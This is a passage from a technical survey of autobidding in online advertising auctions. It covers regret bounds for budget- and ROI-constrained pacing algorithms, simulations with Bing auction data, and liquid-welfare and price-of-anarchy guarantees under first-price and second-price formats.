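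Without budgets, no small advertiser will declare a maximum bid above 50 cents, because one that bid more could win everything on a day when neither large advertiser wanted the batch, and owe more than it has. The large advertisers declare $1 and usually win, so liquid welfare is at most about $2. The loss grows in proportion to the number of small advertisers.

These results assume that the programs have reached equilibrium, so they do not apply to the changing bids that Lucier and colleagues study. Some evidence covers misreporting to programs that are still learning, but only in simpler settings. Feng and colleagues describe work by Kolumbus and Nisan in which two profit-maximizing bidders without budgets each give a learning program a value to bid with. In second-price auctions, the bidders can gain by giving a false value to one common type of program. In first-price auctions, truthful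 reporting is an equilibrium for a broad class of learning programs.

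## How a single bidder's regret grows while it learns, 2019 to 2025

A market can be efficient while one bidder wins nothing, so the welfare theorems do not protect individual advertisers. Lucier and colleagues argue that even a platform that cares only about efficiency needs a guarantee for each bidder, because advertisers whose programs serve them badly may go back to bidding for themselves. The guarantee is a limit on regret, and how low it can be depends on how much rivals' bids change during the campaign.

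### Spending now or saving for later

If rivals can bid in any way, no bidding program with a budget can be sure of matching the best fixed multiplier. Suppose a value maximizer has $100 to spend over 200 second-price auctions. In each of the first 100, the impression is worth $2 and the highest rival bid is $1. The other 100 can go one of two ways.

| | Rounds 1 to 100 | Rounds 101 to 200 | Best fixed multiplier | Value it wins |
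|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | $2 of value for $1 | nothing of value | 0.6 | $200 |
| Scenario B | $2 of value for $1 | $4 of value for $1 | 0.4 | $400 |

In scenario B, a bidder with a multiplier of 0.4 bids 80 cents in the first half and loses every auction, then bids $1.60 in the second half and wins them all.

During the first half, the program cannot know which scenario it is in. If it spends x dollars by round 100, it ends with at most 2x dollars of value in scenario A and 400 − 2x in scenario B, so its regret is at least 200 − 2x in A and 2x in B. These bounds add up to $200 for any x, so its regret is at least $100 in one of the scenarios. Choosing x at random does not help, because the bounds on its average regret also add up to $200. If the campaign is 1,000 times as long and the budget 1,000 times as large, the regret is also 1,000 times as large, so it grows linearly with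 the length of the campaign.

Researchers call this the *spend-or-save dilemma*. One response is to settle for a guaranteed share of the best possible result. Balseiro and Gur found that the largest share any program can guarantee a utility maximizer in the long run is the per-round budget divided by the highest possible value. With a budget of 50 cents a round and values of up to $4, that share is one eighth. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, a rule from 2008 guarantees a share of 1/(1 + ln(U/L)) when every payment is small compared with the budget and the return per dollar always lies between L and U. If returns range from $2 to $4 per dollar, the share is 59%.

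### A separate target for each round

Gaitonde and colleagues kept the aim of vanishing regret but changed the benchmark. In each round, the new benchmark uses the multiplier whose expected payment equals the per-round budget ρ, or bids full value if that would cost less than ρ on average. The expectation is over the bidder's value and the rival bids, given everything that has happened so far.

Lucier and colleagues added the ROI target. Their benchmark also finds the pacing variable at which expected value equals r times expected payment, or sets it to 0 if none exists, and then uses the larger of the two pacing variables.

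Suppose every impression is worth $1 to a bidder in second-price auctions, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. A bid of b wins with probability b and costs b²/2 per auction on average.

- If ρ is 12.5 cents, the budget calls for a bid of 50 cents, so μ = 1.
- If r is 3, the ROI target calls for a bid of about 67 cents, so μ = 0.5.
- The benchmark uses the larger μ and bids 50 cents.

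If the rivals double their bids, so that the highest is anywhere up to $2, the budget allows a bid of about 71 cents and its μ falls to 0.41. The ROI target still limits the bid to 67 cents, because the chance of winning and the average cost have both halved. The ROI target is now the tighter limit, so the benchmark bids 67 cents.

The *path length*, P, measures how far the target moves over the campaign:

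P = Σ |μ*ₜ₊₁ − μ*ₜ|

μ*ₜ is the target in round t. A bidder with two limits has a separate path length for each. In the example, doubling the rival bids adds 0.59 to the budget's path length and nothing to the ROI target's. A permanent change adds to the path length only once, however abrupt it is. If μ*ₜ rises from 0.5 to 1 and falls back every day, it adds 1 to the path length each day.

This benchmark avoids the spend-or-save dilemma because it never saves. In the two scenarios above, if a coin flip breaks ties, it bids $1 in the first half, wins half the auctions and spends $50. It ends with $100 of value in scenario A and $300 in scenario B, both $100 less than the best fixed multiplier. Gaitonde and colleagues accept this weakness deliberately, arguing that spending at a steady target rate can be a sensible goal for a budget management system. The benchmark is less suitable for a retailer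 waiting for the holiday season, since a program can match it while spending most of the budget before the valuable impressions arrive.

### How fast regret grows

The strongest bounds are for *stationary* markets, where values and rival bids come from the same distribution in every round. This reasonably models a small bidder who enters a large market that has already settled. Balseiro and Gur proved that the small-step rule has regret of order √T for a utility maximizer with a budget in second-price auctions. Balseiro and others later removed most of the assumptions about the distribution.

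In *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers*, Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang (2022) obtained the same regret rate for a value maximizer with both a budget and an ROI target in truthful auctions. Their basic algorithm may miss the ROI target by order √T × log T, but a refined version always meets both limits. No algorithm can achieve regret below order √T in general, even with only two actions to choose from.

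The bounds for changing markets are weaker. The table omits constant factors, and its last two rows are for a step size of about 1/√T. Pᴮ is the path length for the budget, and Pᴿ is the path length for the ROI target.

| Setting | Bound on regret | Average loss per round after a million rounds, if the target never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary market, second-price or other truthful auctions | √T | 0.001 |
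| Changing market, budget only | √(Pᴮ + 1) × T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Changing market, budget and ROI target | (Pᴿ + 1)^(1/4) × T^(7/8) + √(Pᴮ + 1) × T^(3/4) | 0.2 |

The second row comes from Gaitonde and colleagues, and the third from Lucier and colleagues. Both results also apply to first-price auctions and hold when an adversary chooses the rival bids. With two limits, the average loss shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes 256 times as many rounds under the T^(7/8) bound, compared with 16 times under T^(3/4) and 4 times under √T.

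Per round, both bounds for changing markets go to zero only if the path length P grows more slowly than √T. A budgeted bidder who knows P in advance can get a smaller bound by taking larger steps, of size √((P + 1)/T), which changes the factor √(P + 1) to (P + 1)^(1/4). For the target that swings every day, P is 30 after a month. If that month has a million rounds, the bound is about 176,000 with the standard step and 75,000 with the larger one.

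The proofs also assume that a small change in the multiplier never changes the expected payment by much. This fails if the highest rival bid is always exactly $1, because a tiny increase in the bidder's own bid can then turn a certain loss into a certain win. A platform can make the assumption hold by adding a little random noise to the bids, which slightly lowers welfare.

### Why small steps track the target

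The small-step rule raises μ after a payment above ρ and lowers it after a payment below ρ. Gaitonde and colleagues show that this amounts to *stochastic gradient descent*, a standard method that moves downhill on a curve using noisy estimates of its slope. Let Zₜ(μ) be the expected payment in round t. The curve for that round is

Hₜ(μ) = ρμ − ∫₀^μ Zₜ(x) dx

and its slope at μ is ρ − Zₜ(μ). A larger μ means a lower bid and a lower expected payment, so the slope rises with μ and the curve is convex. Its lowest point is where the expected payment equals ρ, which is the benchmark's target. The actual payment in a round is a noisy estimate of Zₜ(μ), so on average each step goes downhill.

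The table shows the curve for the bidder with a budget of 12.5 cents per round and a value of $1 per impression, before the rivals double their bids.

| μ | Bid | Expected payment | H(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 50 cents | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.67 | 22 cents | −0.104 |
| 1 | $0.50 | 12.5 cents | −0.125 |
| 2 | $0.33 | 5.6 cents | −0.083 |
| 3 | $0.25 | 3.1 cents | 0 |

The proof then has three steps.

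1. Standard results on gradient descent limit the total *excess*, meaning how far the program is above the lowest point of the curve, summed over all rounds. The limit is of order (P + 1)/η + ηT. The first term is the cost of following a moving target in steps of size η, and the second is the cost of noise. With η = 1/√T and a fixed target, the total is of order √T.
2. A small excess implies that the expected payment is close to ρ. If the payment is off by g and can change by at most λ per unit of μ, then μ must be at least g/λ away from the target. The excess is therefore at least the area of a triangle with height g and base g/λ, which is g²/(2λ).
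3. A payment close to ρ implies that little value is lost. In first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions, each extra unit of value costs at least as much as the units a lower bid would already have won. A program that spends 10% less than the target therefore gets at least 90% of the target's value. One that spends 10% too much runs out of money about 9% early.

The rate is weaker because of the square in step 2. An average excess of 1/√T per round allows an average payment error of about its square root, T^(−1/4), which adds up to T^(3/4) over the campaign. A utility maximizer in second-price auctions avoids the weaker rate because the curve there comes directly from the bidder's own optimization problem, and the excess translates into lost utility without a square root.

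The ROI target complicates the proof because both pacing variables update after every round, but only the larger one sets the bid. The smaller one therefore updates on the result of a lower bid than it would have set, which on average pushes it too low. This error is harmless because a variable that is too low can only make the program bid too high, and since the program never breaks either limit, it loses no value relative to the target by doing so. The proof needs to count only the rounds in which μ is above the target.

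The second complication weakens the rate from T^(3/4) to T^(7/8). The ROI variable responds to slack, and near μ = r − 1, slack is a poor measure of value. With r = 2, an impression worth $1 that costs 50 cents adds a dollar of value but no slack, so a program that misses many such impressions has nearly the same slack as one that wins them. Lucier and colleagues therefore accept the regret from a range of width β next to r − 1, which is at most about βT. Elsewhere, converting slack into value multiplies the T^(3/4) error by about r/β. The total is smallest when β is about T^(−1/8), which makes both parts of order T^(7/8).

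### Auctions where one multiplier is not enough

In first-price auctions, even a program that matches the best fixed multiplier may do badly. *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao, 2024) gives an example in which impressions are worth 50 cents or $1 with equal chance, the highest rival bid is always 50 cents, and the bidder can spend an average of 50 cents a round. If the bidder always bids 50 cents, it wins every impression and gets an average value of 75 cents a round. No fixed multiplier can match that. With a multiplier of 0.5, the bidder wins only the $1 impressions. With a multiplier of 1, it wins every impression but pays a full dollar for the $1 ones, so it runs out of money two thirds of the way through the campaign. Either way, it gets an average value of 50 cents a round.

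The benchmark is the best smooth function from values to bids, a class that includes fixed multipliers and fixed bids. In a stationary market, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and the bidder always meets both limits. This result covers first-price auctions, second-price auctions and mixtures of the two.

The program has to see the highest rival bid after every round. With *bandit feedback*, it learns only whether it won and what it paid, and its regret in first-price auctions must be at least of order T^(2/3) in some markets. This is true even if every impression has the same value and there is no ROI target. Roughly, the bidder has to find one bid that is slightly better than many similar ones. Suppose there are 100 candidate bids and the best is better by 1 cent a round. Detecting that difference takes about 10,000 trials of each bid, or a million rounds in all. By then,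 the bidder has lost about $10,000, which is T^(2/3) for T = 1,000,000. The best program they found for bandit feedback has regret of order T^(3/4). It needs to know the distribution of its own values, and those values must be unrelated to the rival bids.

The programs of Gaitonde and Lucier need only bandit feedback, but their guarantees compare them only with multipliers.

### When every bidder learns at the same rate

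The bounds for changing markets cover any rivals, so they also cover rivals that run the same program. Unfortunately, they are then too weak to be useful. If every rival takes steps of size η, the target can move by an amount of order η in each round, so the path length may be as large as ηT. For a budgeted bidder, the general bound is of order

√(T × ((P + 1)/η + ηT))

With P = ηT, P/η equals T, so the bound is at least of order T for every η. Regret is at most linear in T anyway, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

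A bidder does have a regret guarantee if it learns in much larger steps than its rivals. If its steps are 1/√T in a campaign of T rounds, and its rivals' steps are a fraction f of that, its regret is at most of order T × √f. Its regret per round therefore vanishes if f shrinks towards zero as the campaign gets longer. If f is 1%, the bound is on the order of T/10. But the same analysis gives the slower rivals no useful guarantee, so it cannot cover every bidder at once.

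Lucier and colleagues note the same gap for their program. In December 2025, Gaitonde and colleagues still listed vanishing regret for all bidders at once as an open question. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published an impossibility result for no-regret learning among several bidders. The path-length argument assumes that the rivals' steps always move the target as far as possible, but in ordinary markets many of those steps may cancel out. Both groups therefore ran simulations, measuring regret against the best fixed multiplier, the benchmark that no program can match against an adversary.

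### Sixteen bidders in simulated markets

Lucier and colleagues simulated 16 bidders over 9,000 rounds, all using the same program. Every bidder had an ROI target of r = 1.5 and the same per-round budget, either 15 or 25 cents. Each bidder valued impressions at up to $1, with values drawn from a uniform distribution, a bell curve, or a bell curve with values correlated across bidders. Running each combination of budget and distribution in first-price and second-price auctions gave 12 settings. The program's budget variable started at a less cautious value than in the theorem.

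The table gives the exponent a of a curve of the form T^a fitted to one bidder's regret in each setting. The exponent is below 1 if regret is vanishing.

| Auction and per-round budget | Uniform values | Bell curve | Correlated bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 15 cents | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| First-price, 25 cents | no fit | 0.34 | no fit |
| Second-price, 15 cents | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
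| Second-price, 25 cents | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

In the two settings without a fit, regret was small but rose and fell over time. All ten exponents are below the theorem's 7/8, even though the theorem does not cover bidders who all learn in the same way. The multipliers often did not settle within the 9,000 rounds, but regret per round still fell.

For comparison, Lucier and colleagues had all the bidders use other programs. The basic program of Feng, Padmanabhan and Wang had somewhat lower regret but slightly missed some ROI targets. An "optimistic" variant of their own program performed almost identically to the original. They also tried two naive programs, one that always used the multipliers that looked best on past data and one that did the same but chose at random 10% of the time. Each broke at least one limit by a wide margin in every setting. Liquid welfare was similar for all the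 programs, so in these markets their program's main advantage was keeping to the limits.

These markets barely test the choice between spending now and saving for later. The platform sold one impression a round, worth at most $1, so the 16 bidders together could never spend more than $1 a round. Their combined budgets were $2.40 or $4 a round, so the average bidder left more than half its budget unspent. The budget probably mattered mostly through the program's low opening bids, which were 23% of value with the smaller budget and 33% with the larger one. This difference may be why regret grew faster with the smaller budget.

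An exponent fitted over 9,000 rounds also cannot show how regret grows later. Suppose regret is 20 × √T + 0.02 × T, which is linear in the long run. At 9,000 rounds, the first term is about ten times the second, and the fitted exponent would be about 0.54. After a million rounds, the two terms are equal, and from then on the bidder loses at least 2 cents a round.

### Simulations with data from Bing

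Gaitonde and colleagues used a week of data from Microsoft's Bing advertising platform, covering about 2.4 million auctions in April 2022. The data included campaign budgets and predicted click rates. Campaigns that entered fewer than 1,000 auctions kept their original bids, and a bidding program set the bids for the rest. To simulate longer campaigns, they ran through the week up to 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the auctions.

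They compared four update rules. *Gradient descent* is the basic small-step rule, and *optimistic gradient descent* is the variant described earlier. *Adam*, widely used to train neural networks, averages past steps and rescales them by their recent size. The *multiplicative* rule, adapted from Borgs and colleagues, raises or lowers μ by a fixed percentage, depending only on whether the last payment was above or below ρ. With a per-round budget of $1, it reacts the same way to a payment of $1.01 as to one of $10.

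| Rule | Regret exponent, second-price | Liquid welfare, second-price | Regret exponent, first-price | Liquid welfare, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.573 | 22.84 | 0.540 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 0.574 | 22.84 | 0.538 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 0.565 | 22.65 | 0.547 | 23.15 |
| Multiplicative | 0.679 | 22.60 | 0.692 | 23.14 |

The exponents are for value maximizers, and welfare is in arbitrary units. The basic rule's regret grew more slowly than T^(3/5) in both auctions, and also for utility maximizers in second-price auctions, where the exponent was 0.584. Gaitonde and colleagues had suggested that optimistic methods might help close the gap in the theory, but here the optimistic rule did no better than the basic one. Adam's regret grew slightly more slowly in second-price auctions but was higher over the simulated campaign lengths. The multiplicative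 rule was clearly worse on regret. Adam and the multiplicative rule also produced about 1% less liquid welfare than gradient descent, a small but statistically significant difference.

These markets are more realistic than those with 16 identical bidders because their campaigns differ in size, budget and audience. But they repeat the same week, which makes them more predictable than real markets, where new advertisers arrive and demand changes with the season. Gaitonde and colleagues also tuned each rule's settings on the simulated data, separately for each auction format. A platform cannot do this for new traffic.

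The exponents also describe the campaigns as a group, because each data point in the fit is one campaign at one length. The slope therefore combines the growth of each campaign's regret with differences between large and small campaigns. If large campaigns lose less per auction for other reasons, such as a better starting multiplier, the fitted exponent is lower than that of any single campaign. Some campaigns could therefore have linear regret even though the exponent for the group is 0.57.

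## Whether low regret alone guarantees welfare, 2022 to 2026

The theorems that guarantee half the optimal welfare apply only when bidders follow particular update rules, and a platform often cannot tell which rule an outside program uses. A guarantee for every program that gives its advertiser low regret would be more useful. Economists have one for bidders without budgets. With budgets, whether low regret is enough depends on the auction format and on how high the winners bid.

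### The smoothness argument

The guarantee for bidders without budgets relies on *smoothness*. Tim Roughgarden developed the idea for games in general, and Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos adapted it to auctions in 2013. The aim is to find a simple strategy for each bidder that would do reasonably well whatever its rivals did.

In a first-price auction, the bidder can simply bid half its value. Suppose an impression is worth v to a bidder, and its winner currently pays p. If a bid of v/2 would win, the bidder would make a profit of v/2. If it would lose, some rival is bidding at least v/2, so p is at least v/2. In both cases,

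profit from bidding half ≥ v/2 − p

If v is $1 and p is 30 cents, the profit is 50 cents and the right side is 20 cents. If p is 70 cents, the profit is zero and the right side is −20 cents.

The welfare bound for utility maximizers has a three-line proof. A bidder's *optimal share* is the set of impressions it would receive in the best allocation.

1. Bidding half is a fixed multiplier, so a bidder with low regret makes at least half the value of its optimal share, minus the current prices of those impressions, minus its regret.
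2. Optimal shares do not overlap, so total profit is at least half the best possible welfare, minus total payments, minus total regret.
3. Total profit plus total payments equals welfare, so welfare is at least half the optimum minus total regret.

The argument holds regardless of how the bidders learn or whether their bids settle, because the alternative strategy does not depend on the rivals' bids. The regret benchmark therefore already includes that strategy.

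A strategy that picks the multiplier at random between 0 and about 0.63, with higher multipliers more likely, gives a better bound. Its average profit is at least 0.63v − p, so the same three-line argument gives the 63% guarantee mentioned earlier. An auction is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if every bidder has a strategy whose profit is at least λ times the value of its target, minus μ times the rival bids that the target would displace. (This μ is unrelated to the pacing variable.) When winners pay their own bids, the price of anarchy is at most max(1, μ)/λ. Bidding half the value gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, for a bound of 2.

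### How budgets break the argument

A bidder with a budget may not be able to afford the alternative strategy. Suppose an advertiser has $10 and values each of 100 impressions at $1. Bidding 50 cents on every impression could cost $50, so the advertiser would run out of money after winning 20 impressions and make a profit of $10, while Step 1 might require a profit of nearly $50.

Step 3 also fails, because a bidder's contribution to liquid welfare is capped at its budget. A bidder can therefore make a large profit that adds almost nothing to the total.

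In second-price auctions, the result can be a nearly complete loss. Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions*, present an example by Gaitonde and colleagues with two utility maximizers. With 10,000 auctions, it looks like this:

| | Value per impression | Budget | Bid | Impressions won | Total payment | Profit | Contribution to liquid welfare |
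|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $1 | $100 | $1 | 10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Bidder 2 | $1 | $10,000 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Neither bidder has any regret, because bidder 1 gets everything for free and bidder 2 would have to pay $1 for each impression, which would leave it no profit. Yet liquid welfare is $100, only 1% of the $10,000 optimum that the market would reach if bidder 2 won every impression. The share falls to 0.1% if bidder 1 has only $10. The same thing can happen with value maximizers who may not bid above their value. For example, if bidder 2 values impressions at 99 cents, it cannot win any.

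Bidder 1's high bid keeps bidder 2 out but costs bidder 1 nothing, so payments no longer cover the lost value.

Low regret alone allows bidder 2 to bid nothing forever, but the small-step pacing rule would raise its bid. Bidder 2 pays nothing, so its pacing variable would fall until it bid its full $1. Bidder 1 would then have to pay $1 to win, which is 100 times its per-round budget, and would bid below $1 for about the next 99 rounds. Bidder 2 would win at least 99% of the impressions from then on.

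### First-price auctions with any low-regret program

In a first-price auction, bidder 1 would have to pay $1 for every impression it kept from bidder 2 and would run out of money after 100 rounds. Fikioris and Tardos use this difference to prove a guarantee for first-price auctions that does not depend on the algorithm.

The bidders are utility maximizers with budgets, and their values may follow any pattern over time. The benchmark is the profit from the best fixed multiplier between 0 and 1, used until the budget runs out. A bidder has a *competitive ratio* of γ if its profit is at least 1/γ of the benchmark, apart from a small regret term. The definition allows γ above 1 because the spend-or-save dilemma prevents any program with a budget from always matching this benchmark.

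If every bidder has a competitive ratio of at most γ, the price of anarchy is at most γ + 1/2 + O(1/γ), where the last term shrinks as γ grows. There is also an error proportional to the number of bidders and their regret. The exact formula gives these bounds:

| γ | Share of the benchmark profit that each bidder secures | Price of anarchy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.41 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 2.58 |
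| 2 | 50% | 2.87 |
| 4 | 25% | 4.67 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.56 |

For γ = 1, the proof considers what each bidder would have earned with a multiplier of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

- **The bidder has already won more value than its budget.** It contributes its whole budget, which is at least what it would contribute under the best allocation.
- **A multiplier of 0.71 would use up its money.** Each dollar would then buy at least $1.41 of value, for a profit of at least 41 cents per dollar of budget. A bidder with no regret must be doing at least as well.
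- **A multiplier of 0.71 would leave money over.** Every lower multiplier is then affordable too, so the smoothness argument applies with a random multiplier between 0 and 0.71.

In the worst case, a bidder's liquid welfare has to account for its own optimal contribution and, through its payments, for value lost by others equal to √2 times that contribution. The total is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, times the contribution.

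The bound has to grow with γ because the price of anarchy can be as high as γ. For example, suppose one bidder values every impression at $1 and its only rival values them at almost nothing. If the first bidder bids zero in three quarters of the rounds, the rival wins those rounds. The first bidder then earns about a quarter of what it could have earned, so γ is 4, and welfare is also about a quarter of the optimum.

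Fikioris and Tardos also give a bidding program that achieves a competitive ratio of T/B with high probability when values are at most $1 and the budget grows faster than √T, even if an adversary chooses the values and the rival bids. The program chooses from a finite list of multipliers and treats the budget as a resource that each choice uses up. With a per-round budget of 25 cents, γ is 4, and the welfare theorem guarantees about 21% of the optimum. Pacing programs guarantee half, but the pacing theorems require every round's values to come from the same distribution. Programs may also do much better than T/B in practice. The welfare theorem uses only the profits bidders actually made, so a platform could calculate each bidder's γ from its records and then apply the bound.

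If each additional impression is worth less to a bidder than the one before, the bound becomes (2 + γ + √(γ² + 4))/2, which is about 2.62 for γ = 1.

### Bidders who care partly about money

In practice, advertisers may fall somewhere between value maximizers and utility maximizers. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, give each bidder a payment sensitivity σ between 0 and 1. The bidder maximizes

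value − σ × payment

A value maximizer has σ = 0, and a utility maximizer has σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, buying a $1 impression for 60 cents is worth 70 cents to the bidder.

The 2025 paper covers ROI constraints in first-price auctions. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, in *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets*, add budgets. Both papers bound the price of anarchy of coarse correlated equilibria, counting only alternative strategies that respect a bidder's constraints on average. The bounds depend on which bidders are present:

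| Bidders | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximizers only | 2 | 2 |
| All with σ = 0.5 | at most 1.69 | 2 |
| Utility maximizers only | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Value and utility maximizers | 2.19 | 2.19 |

With budgets, the bound stays at 2 as long as no bidder's σ exceeds about 0.8. Above that, it rises smoothly to 2.19 as the highest σ approaches 1. Without budgets, the bound is at most 1.83 if every bidder has a σ of at least 0.74, however much the bidders differ.

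The proof finds values of λ and μ for each type of bidder and then balances them against one another. To handle budgets, it replaces any bidder whose value at equilibrium exceeds its budget with a value maximizer that has no budget, but whose value for any set of impressions is capped at the original budget. Utility maximizers with budgets therefore have the same bound as a mixture of utility and value maximizers without budgets, which is why 2.19 appears three times in the table.

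Kroll and colleagues describe a single-item auction that comes close to this loss. ChatGPT drafted the example, and the researchers then checked and rewrote it. Bidder 1 values the item at $100 but can spend only 55 cents on average, while bidder 2 values it at $1 and has plenty of money. In each auction, both submit the same random bid, which is zero 16% of the time and otherwise up to 84 cents. Bidder 1 wins ties above zero, and bidder 2 wins ties at zero.

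Bidder 1 wins 84% of the time and spends its full budget, an average of 55 cents per auction. Bidder 2 wins for free the other 16% of the time, for an average profit of 16 cents. Bidder 1's random bids are distributed so that any other bid up to 84 cents would also earn bidder 2 an average of 16 cents, so bidder 2 has no reason to change. Bidder 1 cannot do better within its budget. Liquid welfare averages 55 + 16 = 71 cents. A planner could give bidder 1 the item about once in 180 auctions, enough to reach its 55-cent cap, and give bidder 2 the rest, for an average of about $1.54. The ratio of the planner's welfare to the bidders' is about 2.18, and it approaches 2.19 as bidder 1's value grows.

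If the two bidders repeat this auction over a long campaign, each has at most vanishing regret relative to a fixed multiplier. The worst possible price of anarchy in the setting of Fikioris and Tardos is therefore between 2.19 and 2.41 for γ = 1. Their own example gave a lower bound of 2.

The example depends on the two bids being correlated, which coarse correlated equilibria allow. Correlation can increase the welfare loss even without budgets. For utility maximizers in a first-price auction, the price of anarchy bound is about 1.16 when bidders randomize independently, but 1.58 when their bids may be correlated.

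Reserve prices based on value estimates also help in these markets. If each reserve is at least a fraction η of the highest value for the item, the bound without budgets is 2 − η for value maximizers and e/(e − 1 + η) for utility maximizers. When η is 0.5, these are 1.5 and about 1.23. The results require every item to sell, which some coarse correlated equilibria do not ensure. For repeated auctions of a single item, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the item always sells in the equilibria that regret-minimizing programs produce.

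### A linear program for other auction formats

In September 2026, Kroll and colleagues extended these results for utility maximizers with budgets to several other auctions. They handle the unaffordable strategy by having the bidder use it only some of the time. If the strategy targets $50 of value and the bidder's budget is $10, the bidder uses it with probability 20% and otherwise stays out of the auction. The average cost is then at most $10, provided the strategy costs no more on average than the target is worth. The profit guarantee shrinks to 20% of its original size, but so does the target, because liquid welfare counts only $10 of the $50. The smoothness inequality therefore still holds, with the bidder's capped value in place of its full value.

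The rest of the proof is a *linear program*, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. It uses four averages for each bidder:

- L is its contribution to liquid welfare.
- P is its payment.
- W is the most it could have paid for what it won, given its bids.
- C is the total of the rival bids that its optimal share would displace.

If V is the bidder's contribution under the best allocation, these averages must satisfy four conditions:

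1. A bidder whose value reaches its budget has L ≥ V.
2. Any other bidder has L ≥ λV − μC + P, because the alternative strategy is not more profitable than what it does now.
3. Every bidder has L ≥ W ≥ P.
4. Over all bidders, total C is at most total P if winners pay their bids, and at most total W in a second-price auction.

The program finds the smallest total L that satisfies the conditions. When bidders pay their own bids, the price of anarchy is at most the larger of 1/λ and 1 + μ/λ. The 1 in the second expression comes from bidders who have reached their budgets, because each must account for its own optimal contribution and its payments must also cover value that other bidders lost. In first-price auctions, the best choice is μ ≈ 0.543 and λ ≈ 0.457, which makes both expressions about 2.19.

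In second-price auctions, a bidder can bid high enough to win its optimal share almost every time, so λ and μ are both essentially 1. The conditions then imply that the optimum is at most total L plus total W. Each bidder's W is at most its L, so the bound is 2.

The bounds in this table are all tight:

| Auction | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Second-price, no overbidding | 2 | 2 |
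| Generalized second-price, no overbidding | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Several identical items at a uniform price, no overbidding | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| All-pay | 2 | 3 |

In an *all-pay auction*, every bidder pays its bid, even if it loses. The first-price bound also applies when each bidder must use one multiplier for all its bids. It covers bidders who value each item separately and many whose items partly substitute for one another. For the broader class of *subadditive* valuations, where a bundle is worth at most the sum of its parts, Kroll and colleagues show only that the first-price bound with budgets is between 2.19 and 3.

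### Why overbidding matters in second-price auctions

The bound of 2 for second-price auctions does not cover the market that achieves only 1% of the optimum, because that market violates the *no-overbidding* condition. This condition requires each bidder's W to be at most its L, its contribution to liquid welfare. In a second-price auction, W is the sum of the bidder's winning bids. Bidder 1's winning bids total $10,000, but it contributes only $100 to liquid welfare. It overbids only in relation to its budget, since it never bids above its value for an impression.

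The bound fails without some condition of this kind, even when budgets play no role. In the earlier example, a bidder bids $2 for an item it values at 1 cent, and that high bid alone keeps out a rival who values the item far more.

Bidders with low regret can still overbid, because a bidder who wins for free has no reason to lower its bid. The bound of 2 therefore applies only to low-regret programs that also keep their winning bids in line with their budgets.

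The pacing rule can break the no-overbidding condition and still secure half the optimum. In the earlier second-price market, bidder 1 values impressions at $100, has $1 to spend per round and faces a rival who values them at $1. Bidder 1 bids $100 every round, so its winning bids are 100 times its contribution, but the market still produces about half the optimum. The pacing rule prevents losers from bidding too low for long, rather than limiting how high winners bid as the no-overbidding condition does.

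### Fixed multipliers and changing bids in first-price auctions

In first-price auctions among value maximizers with budgets, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of bidders if each must use one fixed multiplier, so almost all of the optimal welfare can be lost. The algorithm of Lucier and colleagues, which keeps adjusting its bids, guarantees half of the optimal welfare in these auctions.

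Suppose 100 advertisers each have $100 and value each of 10,000 impressions at $1. Advertiser 1 bids 1 cent every time and wins any ties, so it gets all 10,000 impressions for $100, its whole budget. Another advertiser who bid 2 cents on everything would win everything and owe $200, twice its budget. This is an equilibrium because no advertiser can do better without exceeding its budget. Liquid welfare is $100, but it would be $10,000 if each advertiser won 100 impressions.

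The equilibrium depends on each advertiser making one fixed choice for all the auctions. If another advertiser could randomize and only had to meet its budget on average, it could bid 2 cents half the time and win an average of 5,000 impressions for $100. The 2.19 bound for utility maximizers with a single multiplier relies on this kind of randomization. Kroll and colleagues note that an equilibrium in fixed bids may stop being one when bidders can randomize.

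Under the pacing program, the 99 losing advertisers build up unspent money and raise their bids. When one of them wins too often, it lowers its bid and others win instead.

Regret and equilibrium also treat overspending differently. The regret benchmark is the best fixed multiplier for an advertiser that stops bidding when its money runs out. A bid of 2 cents would win 5,000 impressions before then, so each of the 99 losing advertisers has a regret of at least $5,000, even though the outcome is an equilibrium in fixed multipliers.

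## Cycles, chaos and the difficulty of steering bidders, 2024 to 2026

The pacing programs in the theorems of 2022 and 2023 guarantee at least half the optimum even if their multipliers never settle. Research since 2024 has shown that, even in markets with an equilibrium, the multipliers can cycle forever or follow a path too sensitive to starting conditions to predict. A platform that controls the programs might try to choose a good outcome for them instead, but no efficient algorithm can do this in every market unless some problems widely believed to be hard can be solved efficiently.

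### A rule in continuous time

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, studied value maximizers with ROI targets and no budgets in second-price auctions. The platform sells the same items at every moment, and each bidder scales all its values by one multiplier α. The targets are already built into the values, so every bidder simply has to break even. Each multiplier then changes at the rate

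dα/dt = value won − payment

A bidder raises its multiplier by 0.2 per unit of time when its items are worth 20 cents more than it pays, and lowers it at the same rate when it overspends by 20 cents. A multiplier that starts at 1 or above never falls below 1, because a bidder that bids exactly its value never overpays.

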